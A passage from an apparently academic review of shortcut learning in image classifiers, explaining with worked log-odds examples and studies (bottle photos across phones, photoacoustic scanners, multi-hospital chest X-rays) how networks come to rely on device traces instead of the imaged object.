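The three terms are the prior, the evidence from the core feature and the evidence from the device. Answering 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative gives the highest expected accuracy of any rule based on S and C on data from this distribution. Eastwood and colleagues prove an equivalent formula, which adds the log-odds of the label given S to the log-odds given C and subtracts the prior once, because both include it.

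S and C enter the formula in the same way, even though S belongs to the object and C to the camera. The influence of each therefore depends only on how well it predicts the label in the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose the two classes are equally common, so the prior term is zero. The core feature indicates the right class 80% of the time, so its term is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 in favour of the class it indicates. The device matches the label 90% of the time, so its term is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197.

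When the device and the core feature indicate the same class, their terms add up to 3.584, a probability of 97% for that class. When they disagree, the device's term is larger by 2.197 − 1.386 = 0.811, a probability of 69% for the class that the device indicates. The answer therefore always follows the device, and the core feature changes only the classifier's confidence.

Out of 1,000 training images, S and C are both right in 720 and both wrong in 20. The device alone is right in 180 and the core feature alone in 80. Following the device gives 720 + 180 = 900 correct answers, while following the core feature gives 720 + 80 = 800. The accuracies come apart when the link changes:

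| Images whose device matches the label | Rule fitted to the training data | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% |
| 50%, devices balanced | 50% | 80% |
| 10%, link reversed | 10% | 80% |

The classifier's confidence also becomes unreliable after the reversal. S and C agree on 260 of 1,000 images, and the classifier still gives its predictions on these images a probability of 97%, but only 80 of those predictions (31%) are correct.

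Eastwood and colleagues ran a simulation with similar numbers. The stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other, and only 10% at test time. A small network with ordinary training scored 9.9% on the test. Another network, whose training penalised features that related differently to the label in the two training environments, scored 74.9%.

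A weaker link between device and label can make the classifier's probabilities wrong without lowering its accuracy. If the device matches the label 70% of the time, its term is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, which is less than the core feature's 1.386. The classifier's answer therefore always follows the core feature, and its accuracy stays at 80% even if the link changes. But its probabilities still depend on the device. It gives its answer a probability of 90% when S and C agree and 63% when they disagree. Both figures are correct in training. If the device instead matches the label 50% of the time, the answer is correct 80% of the time in both cases. If the match rate falls to 30%, the answer is correct 63% of the time when S and C agree and 90% of the time when they disagree.

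The AUC would reveal this problem, though accuracy would not, because the AUC depends on how the classifier ranks images. It is 0.86 in training, 0.80 with balanced devices and 0.74 with the link at 30%. The wrong probabilities can also affect decisions. Suppose a clinic orders a further test for anyone whose predicted chance of disease is at least 35%. Among patients whose core feature looks healthy, the classifier predicts a 37% chance for those scanned on one device and 10% for those scanned on the other. Only the first group gets the test, even though the classifier's yes-or-no answers follow the core feature.

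These results depend on the core feature being unreliable. If S were right 95% of the time, its term would be 2.944 and would outweigh the 90% device. If the core feature and the device both match the label perfectly, as print and phone did in one version of the bottle set, the formula gives no reason to prefer either. Which one a network learns then depends on how training works.

### Where the fault lies

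In the worked example, the best possible decision rule for the training distribution uses the device. A better optimiser or more images of the same kind would only bring a classifier closer to the rule that fails. The rule fails because the training data contain a temporary link between device and label, the objective rewards any link that lowers the average loss, and the classifier is then used where the link does not hold.

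Removing device information therefore isn't always an improvement. In the worked example, ignoring the device lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% for as long as the link between device and label lasts. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove a general version of this for methods that remove information about a group, such as patients' sex, from what a network computes. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, such a method cannot remove information that ordinary training would have used without losing some that is relevant to the label. Jones and Glocker think this explains why earlier comparisons, which tested on data from the training distribution, found no consistent benefit from these methods.

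No one can tell from the training data alone whether a link between equipment and label will last. The same 1,000 images could come from a team that photographed each class separately or from a hospital with a firm policy about which patients go to which machine. Jones and colleagues point out that, in medical datasets generally, opposing causal explanations can fit the same observations equally well yet require different handling. They suggest imagining the setting where the model will be used and asking whether each causal path would still exist there. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to answer that question. If every path would remain, ordinary training is appropriate.

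### Should a classifier use a link that really holds?

The portable X-ray machine is a hard case for this test. Suppose 10% of a hospital's X-ray patients have pneumonia, and staff use the portable machine for 60% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A portable image then triples the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. An image from the fixed machine lowers it to about 5%. As long as staff keep choosing machines this way, the choice of machine is real evidence at this hospital, and the correlation is not spurious by the definition above. It becomes spurious if a hospital that uses its portable machine for everyone adopts the same classifier.

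The argument for using the device is that it makes the predictions more accurate. Doctors also take a patient's circumstances into account, and this is generally accepted. Jones and colleagues give a parallel example from brain scans, where forcing a model to ignore age would make its predictions worse because age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system can benefit from information about how the hospital handled a patient, and that in such a system it does not matter whether anyone knows the model is using it.

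Their objection concerns programs that advise a radiologist, who already knows that the patient was too ill to leave the bed. Suppose the program has tripled the odds for that reason, raising the probability from 10% to 25%, and its output doesn't show this. If the radiologist then triples the odds again, the probability becomes 50% because the same evidence has been counted twice.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining an image model's predictions with patient and hospital data as though the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model trained on all the data together. Without the hospital data, the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.86. These losses are small, and the simulation involved no radiologists. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can miss much of the harm from probabilities that are too high.

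A second objection is that policies change. If an outbreak leads the hospital to X-ray everyone at the bedside, a portable image no longer helps predict pneumonia, but the classifier will still triple the odds. The classifier also lowers the score of a patient who walks in with early pneumonia and is X-rayed on the fixed machine, even though that patient's illness is less obvious without the X-ray.

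Eastwood and colleagues propose keeping the unstable feature and relearning how it relates to the label in each new place, without new labels. The worked example can illustrate a simplified version of their method. Suppose the core feature is still right 80% of the time and the classes are still equally common. If the core feature marks 26% of one device's images as positive, the true share r must satisfy 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.26, which gives r = 10%. The link between device and label has reversed, and the classifier can now treat this device as evidence for a negative label. In their simulation, the full method reached 89.2% accuracy, close to the maximum possible 90%.

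The method requires a core feature whose reliability has not changed, and the proof assumes that the core feature and the device are independent given the label. Using portable machines for the sickest patients could easily violate that assumption, since those patients may also have the most visible pneumonia. On Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images from several hospitals, the method did about as well as the alternatives, so the large gain in simulation may not carry over to real scans.

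The case against reading the device from the pixels is stronger for a program that advises a radiologist. A hospital that wants to use this evidence can record the type of machine and enter it separately, as Jones and colleagues suggest for risk factors that an image does not show clearly. Staff can then see how much it contributes, and change or remove it when the policy changes. This works only if the image model does not also use the device trace, because that would count the same evidence twice.

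## Why training favours device traces over the object

The log-odds argument explains why a classifier uses device traces when the core feature is unreliable, but not why Jackson and colleagues' networks learned to recognise the phones when the print alone was enough to tell the bottles apart. That explanation must come from how training arrives at one of the many rules that fit the data.

### Simplicity bias

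Developers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of images. This procedure tends to find simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Several researchers had credited this bias with helping large networks do well on new data.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If one class has high values of some quantity and the other has low values, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four cuts.

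They then joined pairs of small pictures, with a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. A common network trained on the photographs alone told the classes apart 95.4% of the time. But four networks trained on 50,000 of the joined pictures used only the digits. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, while replacing the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance.

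In an experiment with artificial data, a simple cue predicted the correct label 95% of the time, and several complex cues predicted it every time. Networks of six sizes all relied on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple cue, networks of the same sizes reached 100%, which shows that they could learn the complex cues.

A phone's colour cast looks like a simple cue in this sense, because one threshold on the average redness might be enough to detect it, while reading a batch code takes many steps. But nobody has counted the pieces for either. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the evidence for extreme simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets, because there was no general definition of a feature. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game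 Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), treats learning as finding a short description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule plus corrections for the images that the rule gets wrong. Suppose that a phone rule is right 95% of the time, and that a perfect print rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the phone rule takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the print rule gives the shorter description only above about 35,000 images. If the phone rule is always right, it needs no corrections and gives the shorter description however many images there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. Their theory also predicts that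 more data can sometimes do harm, because a complex but unreliable cue from the surroundings can become worth learning. Some subtle device traces might be such cues.

### How a shortcut holds back the core feature

A simple cue can also slow the learning of a complex one. With the logarithmic loss, each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once the network can classify an image confidently from the phone alone, that image contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even if the network hasn't learned to read the print.

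LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called XOR, so neither number alone helps predict it. The third number, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

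Early in training, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially. The weights on XOR also grow, but they start much smaller and almost stop growing once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the counterexamples. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

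More counterexamples can change the outcome. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bottle pictures break the link between phone and manufacturer. At the start, p, the probability the network gives the correct manufacturer, is about 0.5 for every picture, so the 10 exceptions supply 1% of the total gradient. Once the network has learned to predict the manufacturer from the phone, p might be 0.999 for the 990 ordinary pictures and 0.001 for the exceptions. Summing 1 − p then gives 0.99 for the ordinary pictures and 9.99 for the exceptions, so the exceptions supply 91% of the gradient. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this effect can be strong enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models.

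LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support this in part. With a large enough λ, some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. They also derived how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in an idealised single unit. Starting from an XOR weight of 0.01, their formula gives about 13 units of training time with 10% counterexamples, 59 with 1% and 404 with 0.1%. The formula leaves out interactions between units and probably underestimates the time, since XOR remained heavily suppressed in a simulated ten-unit network with 10% counterexamples. With no counterexamples, as in the perfectly paired bottle set, XOR never overtakes the shortcut.

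### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also memorise the exceptions, and so classify them correctly without learning anything general about the object. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. Another was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most birds appear against matching water or land backgrounds.

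The researchers gave the rare combinations extra weight in training and then measured the worst-group error, which is the error on the combination where a network did worst. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on new photographs. The largest networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their worst-group error was over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no overparameterised model did better than 42.4%. Larger models had lower average error on both datasets.

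Sagawa and colleagues think training tends to find the solution with the least to memorise. In the earlier worked example, a model that follows the device has to memorise 100 of the 1,000 images, while one that follows the core feature has to memorise 200. Their simulations fit this account. Increasing the model's size did harm only when the exceptions were few and the spurious feature was informative enough relative to the core feature, and it helped when all combinations were equally common.

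The result applies to training that gives extra weight to rare groups. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every network size, so a smaller network would not have helped. The account also doesn't explain the bottles, because the network has nothing to memorise when the core feature is always right.

### Geometric and statistical skews

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur try to explain why classifiers use a spurious feature even when the task is easy without it. In the tasks they consider, the core feature always predicts the label correctly, a linear boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

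A small linear example helps to show why this is puzzling. Let s be a measure of the print, +1 for one manufacturer and −1 for the other. Let c be the phone, also +1 or −1, which matches the manufacturer in 90% of pictures. The classifier computes w_s·s + w_c·c and answers according to the sign. Given unlimited time on data like this, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights (by their sum of squares) that still give every training picture a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The conditions are:

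w_s + w_c ≥ 1 (phone matches the manufacturer)

w_s − w_c ≥ 1 (phone does not match)

The smallest solution is w_s = 1 and w_c = 0. The phone gets no weight, even if it matches in 99% of pictures.

Real pictures vary in difficulty, however, and a larger group is likely to include harder ones. Suppose the most smudged code among the many pictures that fit the phone rule has s = 0.2, while every exception has s = 1. A classifier that uses only the print now needs w_s = 5. If it also uses the phone, the first condition becomes 0.2w_s + w_c ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is w_s = 1.67 and w_c = 0.67. These weights are much smaller because the phone helps classify the smudged pictures. But an equally smudged picture from the other phone scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33 and is misclassified.

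Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They confirmed that the weights needed to fit the core feature grow with the number of training images, for handwritten digits and small photographs. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain harder images, but they did not establish the reason.

A statistical skew can arise even when every code is perfectly legible, because training stops after a finite time. Starting from zero, the first step changes w_s, the weight on the code, in proportion to 1 and w_c, the weight on the phone, in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. With an exponential loss, w_c settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10, while w_s grows roughly as ln(0.6t), where t is the number of steps times their size. The ratio of w_c to w_s is about 0.17 at t = 1,000 and 0.08 at t = 1,000,000,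 so training a thousand times longer only halves it. At t = 1,000, the model would still classify a new picture with a faint code (s = 0.1) by the phone that took it.

To test for this effect in real networks, the researchers made a control set with two copies of every image, one in which an added cue agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. In a second set, they repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others by 10 to 1. Repeating images does not make any of them harder, so there was no geometric skew. Networks trained on the second set nevertheless relied more on the cue than those trained on the control set, both for digits and for photographs with a coloured line.

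*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes shortcuts to training's tendency towards the max-margin classifier. In its linear experiments, the core feature predicted the label perfectly, but the shortcut had larger values, so a small weight was enough to use it. The model used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the other images. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not got stuck. Evidently, a cue's strength in the input matters as well as how well it predicts the label.

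### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In artificial data with two cues, they made one more available by amplifying it, which is equivalent to repeating it many times in the input. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier so that justified use of a cue did not count as bias.

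Networks relied too heavily on the more available cue, even when it was right 85% of the time and the other cue was right 90% of the time. In that case, the amplification of the two cues differed 64-fold. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and linear networks had little.

In an approximate analysis of networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 70% of the time has μ = 0.52, and one that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification is more than about 2.4 times the other's. These numbers depend on several simplifications and shouldn't be applied directly to a modern network.

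Hermann and colleagues also tested images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour was a cue to the image's class. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less well. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the visible background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings.

A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the label may be hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose as the correlation increased.

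### Why device traces should be easy to learn

Many device traces have the properties that raise availability. The early layers of a convolutional network apply filters a few pixels wide at every position in the image. A demosaicing pattern or a noise texture fits inside such a filter and recurs across the image, and a colour cast affects almost every pixel. The network can detect the trace at each position and average the results. To use a batch code, by contrast, it has to find the code, resolve its dots and compare their spacing.

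Averaging over N positions strengthens a pattern by a factor of √N relative to independent noise. In a 224 × 224 picture, a trace present everywhere gains a factor of 224, while a batch code that covers 40 × 10 pixels gains 20. The true gains are smaller because neighbouring pixels are not independent, but the full-picture trace still has a large advantage.

Some steps of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Jackson and colleagues measured the result directly, finding that their networks learned to recognise cameras faster than manufacturers. Hermann and colleagues measured the effect of area, but with coloured shapes and backgrounds. *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021) cites work in which units in the early layers were highly selective for colour and other basic properties. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance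 Disparities* (2022) cites a finding by Jo and Bengio that convolutional networks depend so heavily on surface statistics that filtering the regular patterns in the training images makes test performance much worse. None of this work measured device traces layer by layer, as later researchers did in large pretrained networks. The claim that training favours these traces because they are local and repeated is therefore an inference, though a plausible one.

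A sensor's fixed pixel pattern lacks this advantage because it differs at every position, so a small filter cannot detect it across the image and average the results.

### Equal scores, different behaviour on a new camera

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that two networks with the same design and training data often fail in different ways, so these biases can't be the whole explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers with about the same score on an internal test. The random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and other random choices, can affect which classifier it produces.

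They distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best classifier for the training data has to use a spurious feature, as in the 90% device example. In an underspecified problem, a classifier that relies on the core feature would score as well on the internal test as one that relies on a spurious feature, so developers cannot use that test to choose between them.

One of their tests used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The network was trained first on ordinary photographs and then on retinal images from the United States and India. The researchers repeated the second stage ten times, changing only the random starting values. They then tested all ten models on the standard test set, which covered four familiar types of camera, and on images from a fifth type absent from training.

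The AUC varied more between models on the new camera type than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. However, a statistical test that accounted for sample size gave p = 0.007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two of the models assigned similarly accurate probabilities on each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

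In this experiment, internal scores could not predict which of the ten models would handle the new camera best. The experiment involved one network design and one new type of camera. It tested an unfamiliar-device shift and does not show that any model had used the camera to predict the disease.

A larger test with ordinary photographs had a similar result. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Simplicity and availability may explain which cues networks tend to use, but the seed still affects how an individual network behaves on images unlike those it was trained on.

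### Networks often learn the object as well

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that relies on a shortcut can still learn features of the object. The last layer of a network combines the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each category, so a network could compute good core features but give them too little weight in that layer.

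They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background. They then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

| Background matches the bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

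Even the network that had never seen a bird against the wrong background could recognise birds once the background was removed. The researchers then kept the earlier layers of a trained network and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from every group. On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they may have had useful bird features from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the other half of the picture almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked if the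 other half was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but it did not work well if that half was a photograph of a car or truck.

This pattern fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory. When the training data had enough counterexamples, their simulated networks developed separate groups of units for the shortcut and the core feature, so a new last layer could give more weight to the core-feature units. The core feature hardly developed when there were almost no counterexamples. A bottle set with perfect pairing and tiny printed differences resembles this hardest case, unless the network has already learned features that can distinguish the print by training on other images.

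Last-layer retraining does not explain why ordinary training gives the shortcut so much weight. It also needs some images in which the spurious link is absent, and a team that photographed each class with a different camera has none. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained classifiers are still susceptible to spurious correlations.

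## Experiments and hospital data in which the device stood in for the answer

Jackson and colleagues trained five common network architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three selections of the bottle pictures from their five phones. They tested every network on the same random tenth of the pictures, in which phone and manufacturer were unrelated. Each accuracy below is the average of four runs with different random seeds.

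### The same bottles with and without the link

The "Balanced" training set contained pictures of both manufacturers' bottles taken with every phone. "Partial" also included both manufacturers, but only in pictures from the iPhone and the Samsung. In "Disjoint", all of Manufacturer 1's pictures came from the iPhone and the Samsung, and all of Manufacturer 2's came from the Huawei and the Redmi.

| Network | Balanced | Partial | Disjoint |
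|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 50.5% |
| ResNet101 | 96.9% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 51.8% |
| AlexNet | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.3% |
| VGG16 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 55.6% |

The comparison between Partial and Disjoint is the most informative. Each uses four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer, so they contain about the same number of pictures, and Disjoint includes more phones. Having too few pictures or phones therefore can't explain why the networks trained on Disjoint failed.

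After training on Disjoint, ResNet34 assigned every iPhone and Samsung picture in the test set to Manufacturer 1, and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture to Manufacturer 2. For each phone, half the test pictures show Manufacturer 1's bottles and half show Manufacturer 2's, so these answers were right about half the time. On pictures from the fifth phone, a Vivo absent from training, the network gave a mixture of answers and was right 54% of the time. Evidently it could not use the print to classify pictures from an unfamiliar phone. Its earlier layers may still have computed something useful about the print, but Jackson and colleagues did not test this by retraining the last layer.

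The networks trained on Partial were tested on three unfamiliar phones, but ResNet34 scored only 1.7 percentage points lower than when trained on Balanced. In this experiment, the correlation shift caused almost all of the drop in performance, and the unfamiliar phones caused very little. That may not be true of phones that differ more, or of pictures taken outside a single room with controlled lighting.

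Jackson and colleagues also looked for tiny changes to a picture that would make ResNet34 switch its answer from Manufacturer 2 to Manufacturer 1. For the Balanced network, these changes clustered around the batch code and other visible details, such as the bottle's plastic seam. For the Disjoint network, they formed pink and green bands in flat, empty parts of the picture.

### Which trace identified the phone

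Jackson and colleagues trained networks to identify the phone that took each image, and removed possible clues one at a time to find out which ones revealed the phone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Pictures | ResNet34 | InceptionV3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| Random colour changes | 99.2% | 99.8% | 76.8% | 88.3% |
| Trained on left halves, tested on right | 99.2% | 99.9% | 81.8% | 85.1% |
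| Random 32 × 32 crops | 66.5% | 94.8% | 77.0% | 87.2% |
| Black-and-white masks | 22.9% | 27.0% | 21.4% | 38.4% |

The colour changes randomised hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, which made white balance useless as a clue. The accuracy of ResNet34 and InceptionV3, which received the full 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, hardly changed. AlexNet and VGG16 received images shrunk to 224 × 224 and lost more accuracy. This fits the expectation that shrinking weakens fine traces but leaves colour intact, so a network with small inputs has to rely more on colour.

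The test with left and right halves checked whether the networks had memorised the sensor's fixed pixel pattern. That pattern is different in every part of the picture, so a network that had memorised it on the left should fail on the right. But ResNet34 and InceptionV3 were almost as accurate as before.

Although a 32 × 32 crop contains about 0.1% of the picture, all the networks identified the phone from it far more often than chance. On average, the crop's position did not matter. The phone's trace must therefore be fine enough to fit in a small crop and present nearly everywhere in the picture.

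The masks were black-and-white versions of the pictures that kept the dots of the batch code but removed colour and texture. Jackson and colleagues reasoned that lens distortion would move the dots, so a network that used it should still recognise the phone. Most networks' accuracy fell almost to chance, which they took as largely ruling out lens distortion. But the masks also ruined the original task of identifying the manufacturer. ResNet34 was right only 48.9% of the time, even though the manufacturers print the dots differently. If networks could not learn this known difference, their failure to detect lens distortion is weak evidence that it was absent. The small crops are better evidence, because distortion is barely visible in them. They show that a network can identify the phone without lens distortion, though it might still use distortion in whole pictures.

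Jackson and colleagues inferred by elimination that the most likely source is the phones' on-board processing, such as sharpening and compression. They do not consider this conclusive, because they did not know exactly how each phone processed its pictures. The tests also show only which traces are enough to identify a phone, and the Disjoint networks may have used others.

### Weaker links between machine and disease

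Phone and manufacturer were either perfectly linked or unrelated in these experiments. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested the cases in between on medical images in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. A photoacoustic scanner sends laser pulses into the body. Blood and other tissues absorb the light and give off ultrasound, which the machine turns into an image. The study included 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Staff in one hospital department had scanned the participants' calves with two machines of the same model.

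One machine had several broken detectors and ring-shaped noise, while every eighth detector on the other responded slightly too early. After the researchers corrected these faults as well as they could, the statistical dependence between image and machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a network could still tell the machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. When the network received only a 3 × 3 mm patch, about 1% of the image, its AUC was 0.98 with all six laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

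Bender and colleagues then trained networks to diagnose the disease from the corrected images. They measured the link between machine and disease with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the machine determines the diagnosis. Every training set had 96 people, with 48 from each machine and 48 with the disease. The numbers of patients and healthy people were:

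| φ | Machine 1: patients / healthy | Machine 2: patients / healthy | Accuracy from the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 / 24 | 24 / 24 | 50% |
| −0.25 | 18 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 62.5% |
| −0.5 | 12 / 36 | 36 / 12 | 75% |
| −1 | 0 / 48 | 48 / 0 | 100% |

Positive values of φ swap the roles of the two machines. The researchers tested all the models on the same 64 subjects, 16 from each combination of machine and health status. They could calculate what the AUC would be for any value of φ in the test data by weighting the four groups differently.

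Models trained on data with no correlation (φ = 0) had a stable AUC whatever the correlation in the test data. Models trained at φ = −0.5 did well only when the test correlation was also negative and at least as strong. Their AUC fell steadily as that correlation weakened and then became positive.

The errors also became uneven between the machines. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom a model calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it calls healthy. At φ = 0, neither differed notably between the machines. The bias was already evident at φ = ±0.25, and the gaps grew as the correlation strengthened. At φ = ±1, both gaps reached 100 percentage points because the models called everyone scanned on one machine diseased and everyone scanned on the other healthy.

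A moderate link had such a large effect partly because the disease was hard to see. Without information about the machine, the AUC for diagnosis was about 0.77, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 70% if the scores of patients and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width. At φ = ±0.5, guessing from the machine alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, so the log-odds rule gives the machine at least as much weight as the signs of disease in a typical image. If the disease were more obvious, the link should have to be stronger before the classifier relies mainly on the machine.

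The models trained at φ = 0 also show that information about the machine can be present in a model without doing harm, since their early layers still clearly carried it but their diagnoses did not noticeably depend on it.

The patients and machines were real, but the correlations were artificial. The two machines were different versions of the same model, one with the European CE mark and one without, so two machines of the same version might differ less. With only 16 people in each test group, the size of each gap is uncertain. Bender and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with a quite different network design.

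### When the hospital predicts the disease

Researchers who use hospital archives don't choose how strongly the device correlates with the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The odds of pneumonia were therefore about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai (0.52) as at NIH (0.012). A network trained to identify the source of an image was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

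On a test set that combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, a rule that used only the hospital, ranking Mount Sinai images above NIH images, had an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative image that are ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. In nearly three quarters of these pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from NIH, so the rule ranked them correctly.

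Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia models on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. Their AUCs were:

| Trained on | Both hospitals combined | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's internal AUC was 0.931, and its external AUC in Indiana was 0.815. Its AUC was lower than in Indiana within each group it had trained on, at 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients. The high internal figure came largely from comparing patients at different hospitals, so it is a poor measure of how well the model can pick out the sick patients within one. In Indiana, the pooled model did better than either of the models trained at a single hospital, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence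 interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Even the combined score doesn't measure a shortcut directly. The model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that Mount Sinai has more pneumonia than NIH, but it reached 0.862 on the combined test, higher than at either hospital alone. It must have tended to rate Mount Sinai patients as more likely to have pneumonia, which may be simply because their lungs looked worse.

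The researchers therefore isolated the effect of prevalence by assembling five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
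| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

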